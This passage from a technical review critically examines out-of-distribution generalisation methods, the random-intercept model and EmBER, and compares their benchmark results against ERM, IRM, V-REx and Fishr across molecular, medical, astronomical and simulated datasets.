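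Accuracy cannot support this conclusion, because the best guess never depends on colour. For every r in the experiment, the probability of label 1 is above one half for even digits of either colour and below one half for odd ones. A network that ignores colour can therefore reach the highest possible accuracy, 78.75% at r = 0.15 and 71.25% at r = −0.15. The results show only which network learned to recognise even digits best. All the networks trained for a single pass through the data, and the penalties had weights between 20 and 100. In Krueger and colleagues' experiments, a strong penalty from the start of training pushed networks towards a constant output.

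The third test used four laboratory assays, each of which records whether a molecule is active. The environments are groups of molecules with the same core structure, and the table gives accuracy on new groups.

| Assay | ERM | IRM | CLOvE | V-REx | Random intercept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCBA-588342 | 0.810 | 0.862 | 0.884 | 0.806 | 0.908 ± 0.007 |
| PCBA-686979 | 0.790 | 0.721 | 0.732 | 0.721 | 0.828 ± 0.000 |
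| PCBA-504332 | 0.649 | 0.653 | 0.728 | 0.663 | 0.866 ± 0.000 |
| PCBA-686978 | 0.654 | 0.727 | 0.725 | 0.693 | 0.771 ± 0.002 |

The random-intercept model also had the lowest log loss (the average cross-entropy) and the best calibration on all four assays. The other methods' results varied greatly between repetitions, with a standard deviation of 0.252 for ERM on the third assay.

The standard deviation of 0.000 on two assays is suspicious. Networks trained separately rarely score exactly the same unless they give almost every molecule the same label. If these networks labelled every molecule inactive, their accuracy equals the share of inactive molecules. In that case, predicting the overall rate of activity for every molecule would give a log loss of 0.459 on the second assay and 0.394 on the third, lower than the random-intercept model's 0.508 and 0.425. AUC would show whether the random-intercept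 model ranks active molecules above inactive ones, but Slavutsky and Blei do not report it.

The last test used Camelyon17, where the task is to detect tumours in microscope images of tissue and each environment is a hospital. The random-intercept model had the highest accuracy and the lowest log loss on held-out hospitals. This is the most realistic of the four tests, but it is weak evidence that hospitals label differently. *Causally Guided Gaussian Perturbations for Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Medical Imaging* (2025) attributes the differences between these hospitals to staining, tissue structure and scanners, all of which affect the images. It also describes a split with three hospitals for training, one for validation and one for testing. Three hospitals are too few to estimate σ precisely. Even if their intercepts were known exactly, a 95% interval for σ would run from about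 half the estimate to six times it.

### Hidden states that become more or less common

Slavutsky, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Environment-Robust Representation Learning with Empirical Bayes*, make a different assumption. Each example has a hidden state h, such as a patient's underlying condition, and environments differ only in how common each state is:

p(x, y | e) = Σₕ p(h|e) p(x|h) p(y|h)

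This resembles class-level shift, where the population of classes is Σₐ P(c|a) P(a) and only the attribute mix P(a) changes. In both, an unobserved variable changes in frequency, but how everything else depends on it stays the same. The hidden state here belongs to a single example, however, while the attribute belongs to a whole class. This setting also has recorded environments and the same labels in training and use.

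The relation between input and label still changes, as it does under label shift. Suppose 10% of patients at one hospital have a disease, and 90% at another. A test is positive for 80% of patients with the disease and 20% of those without it. Of the patients who test positive, 31% have the disease at the first hospital and 97% at the second.

If the hospital is unknown and both are equally likely before the result is seen, the two figures should be weighted by 26% and 74%, because 26% of all positive results come from the first hospital and 74% from the second. This gives 80%, whereas equal weights give 64% because they ignore what a positive result reveals about the hospital. Slavutsky and colleagues prove in a similar example that equal weights remain biased however many environments there are, while the error with correct weights shrinks in proportion to 1/√m for m environments.

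Their method, EmBER, learns these weights. To predict the label of a new input x, it works as follows:

1. For each training environment, estimate the distribution of the hidden state given x. The network that infers the state also needs a label, so average over the possible labels, using a second network's estimate of p(y|x, e).
2. Use a third network to estimate p(e|x), the probability that x came from each training environment.
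3. Combine the distributions of the hidden state using these probabilities as weights.
4. Predict the label from the combined distribution with a fourth network, which is the same for all environments.

Training adjusts all four networks together to maximise, for each example,

E[log p(y|h)] − KL(q(h; x, y) ‖ q(h; x))

where q is the estimated distribution of the hidden state and the expectation is over q(h; x, y). The first term rewards hidden states that predict the label. The second penalises the difference between the state inferred with the label and the state inferred without it, because the label is missing when the model is in use.

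### The balancing term in EmBER

Theorem 1 of the paper splits the average of this objective into a separate objective for each environment, averaged over environments, plus a term that compares them:

R = E[KL(q(h; x, y, e) ‖ q(h; x, y))] − E[KL(q(h; x, e) ‖ q(h; x))]

Both parts measure how far each environment's hidden-state distribution is from the combined distribution. The first part uses distributions inferred with the label, and the second uses distributions inferred without it. Slavutsky and colleagues therefore class EmBER as an environment-balancing method whose penalty follows from the model, with no λ to choose.

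The term only loosely resembles the earlier penalties. Training maximises the objective, so it discourages differences in the second part but rewards them in the first. If all the estimated distributions are exact, R equals −I(y; e | x), the negative of the information that the environment adds about the label once the input is known. The paper does not state this result, but it follows from the model's assumptions. In the two-hospital example, with the disease as the label, the average log loss is 0.25 if the hospital is known and 0.50 if it is not, so R is −0.25. The term accounts for not knowing the hospital and does not push the hospitals towards equal losses.

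The theorem also explains why EmBER has to estimate p(e|x) during training. Each example normally appears in only one environment. If training gave that environment all the weight, both parts of R would be zero, and the networks would never learn to combine environments.

### EmBER's results

The table gives accuracy in new environments for the first three experiments.

| Method | Simulation | Coloured MNIST variant | Quasars and stars |
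|---|---|---|---|
| EmBER | 0.928 | 0.787 | 0.921 |
| ERM | 0.577 | 0.650 | 0.897 |
| IRM | 0.573 | 0.747 | 0.891 |
| V-REx | 0.572 | 0.684 | 0.892 |
| Fishr | 0.582 | 0.639 | 0.894 |

In the simulation, the hidden state is a number h. The inputs include noisy values of cos h and sin h, which repeat every 2π, and a weak signal of h itself. The label depends on sin(h/2), which changes sign when h increases by 2π. Two examples whose h differs by 2π can therefore look almost identical but usually have opposite labels. In each environment, h comes from only one of six ranges, so the label is easy to predict there. EmBER came close to the best possible accuracy of 0.934.

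This setup suits EmBER very well because the environment labels reveal the range of h during training. Slavutsky and colleagues also added a term, used only in this experiment, that trains the third network to identify the environment. ERM has to learn the alternating pattern without that help, from 3,000 examples. With 36 training environments instead of six, and six times as many examples, ERM reached 0.931 and EmBER 0.932. Since the test environments come from the same population as the training ones, ERM has the right target and mainly needs more data or longer training.

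EmBER's advantage depends on the weights. With 12 training environments, replacing them with equal weights at test time lowered accuracy from 0.932 to 0.594.

In the Coloured MNIST variant, the hidden state is one of four prototypes, each with its own usual colour, label and mix of digits. Red mostly goes with label 0 in four of the six training environments and with label 1 in the other two. At test time, 98% of images come from the prototypes in which red goes with label 1. EmBER had the highest accuracy, but its standard deviation of 0.071 exceeds its lead of 0.040 over IRM. Slavutsky and colleagues tested significance on log loss and found no significant advantage for EmBER over IRM (p = 0.203) or V-REx (p = 0.140).

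The quasar results are the clearest on real data. The task is to tell quasars from stars by their brightness in different colours, and the environments are parts of the sky. EmBER's log loss was 0.221, compared with 0.382 for V-REx and 0.390 for ERM, and it significantly outperformed every other method (p < 0.001). For every test object, it gave the most weight to the same training environment, the one with the most similar brightness distribution. Much of the gain may therefore come from choosing a suitable environment. The paper's text defines the environments by absolute Galactic latitude, which cannot exceed 90°, but its figures label the most heavily weighted environment 72° to 144°, so it is unclear how the sky was divided.

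In the microbiome experiment, the methods predicted colorectal cancer from gut bacteria, training on three groups of patients and testing on a fourth. Accuracy was 0.591 for EmBER, 0.588 for IRM, 0.587 for ERM and 0.571 for V-REx. EmBER's log loss of 0.850 was significantly lower than ERM's 1.685 and IRM's 1.548, but not significantly lower than V-REx's 0.903 (p = 0.543). Predicting a probability of 50% for every patient would give a log loss of 0.693, so none of the methods produced useful probabilities. EmBER and V-REx were mostly less overconfident than the others.

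In the last experiment, the models predicted which intensive-care patients would develop sepsis after their first 24 hours. EmBER had an AUC of 0.740, compared with 0.724 for IRM, 0.697 for V-REx and Fishr, and 0.692 for ERM. EmBER's lead over IRM was again not significant (p = 0.112). IRM's lead over ERM suggests that a balancing penalty can help on this task. The test patients came from a data source that also supplied two of the five training groups, so the experiment did not test the models on an entirely new hospital system.

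### Average and worst-case aims

Both new methods are designed to perform well on average over environments like those in training, whereas *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* defines domain generalisation as minimising the highest loss over all possible environments. Suppose one model has an error of 5% in nine hospitals and 60% in a tenth, while another has an error of 15% in all ten. The first has the lower average error, 10.5%, but the second has the lower worst-case error. A company that sells predictions to many hospitals might prefer the first model, but patients at the tenth hospital would prefer the second.

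Other methods aim for something between these two. *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization* (Eastwood, Robey and colleagues, 2022) minimises a quantile of the loss across environments, such as the level that 90% of environments stay below. *Set Valued Predictions For Robust Domain Generalization* (Tsibulsky, Nevo and Shalit, 2025) trains models to meet a fixed standard in as many environments as possible. These models can output a set of candidate labels when a single label is too risky, but training keeps the sets small.

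The case for the penalties is strongest when a new environment may lie far outside the training population. Creager and colleagues describe generalising to such environments as the purpose of invariant learning. In the original Coloured MNIST, a method designed for good average performance over environments like the two in training should use colour, and it would then fail in the test environment. A random intercept would not help, because both labels are equally common in each environment and only the strength of the link between colour and label varies. Every γₑ would therefore be close to zero, and the model would behave like ERM.

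The comparisons may also understate how well the penalties can perform. In the quasar experiment, validation selected the smallest available penalty weight, 0.01, for IRM, V-REx and Fishr, which probably made all three similar to ERM. The two main simulations match the new methods' assumptions about environments, as Coloured MNIST matched IRM's.

Like the original penalties, both methods need recorded environments, and EmBER's training time grows quickly with their number. With 36 environments, EmBER took 173 seconds to train, compared with 11 for ERM and 21 for V-REx.

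Neither paper tests its method on classes that are absent from training, and it is not obvious how to adapt either method to them. EmBER assumes that the input adds no information about the label once the hidden state is known. If the hidden state for a pair of face images recorded only that both people have dark hair, this assumption would fail, because the images would still help to show whether they are the same person. The hidden state would have to include both identities, but new people's identities never occur in training. A random intercept for each subset of classes would be easier to add, but it would shift the scores of all pairs in a subset equally. The order of those scores, and therefore the AUC within the subset, would stay the same unless the intercept also changed what the network learns.
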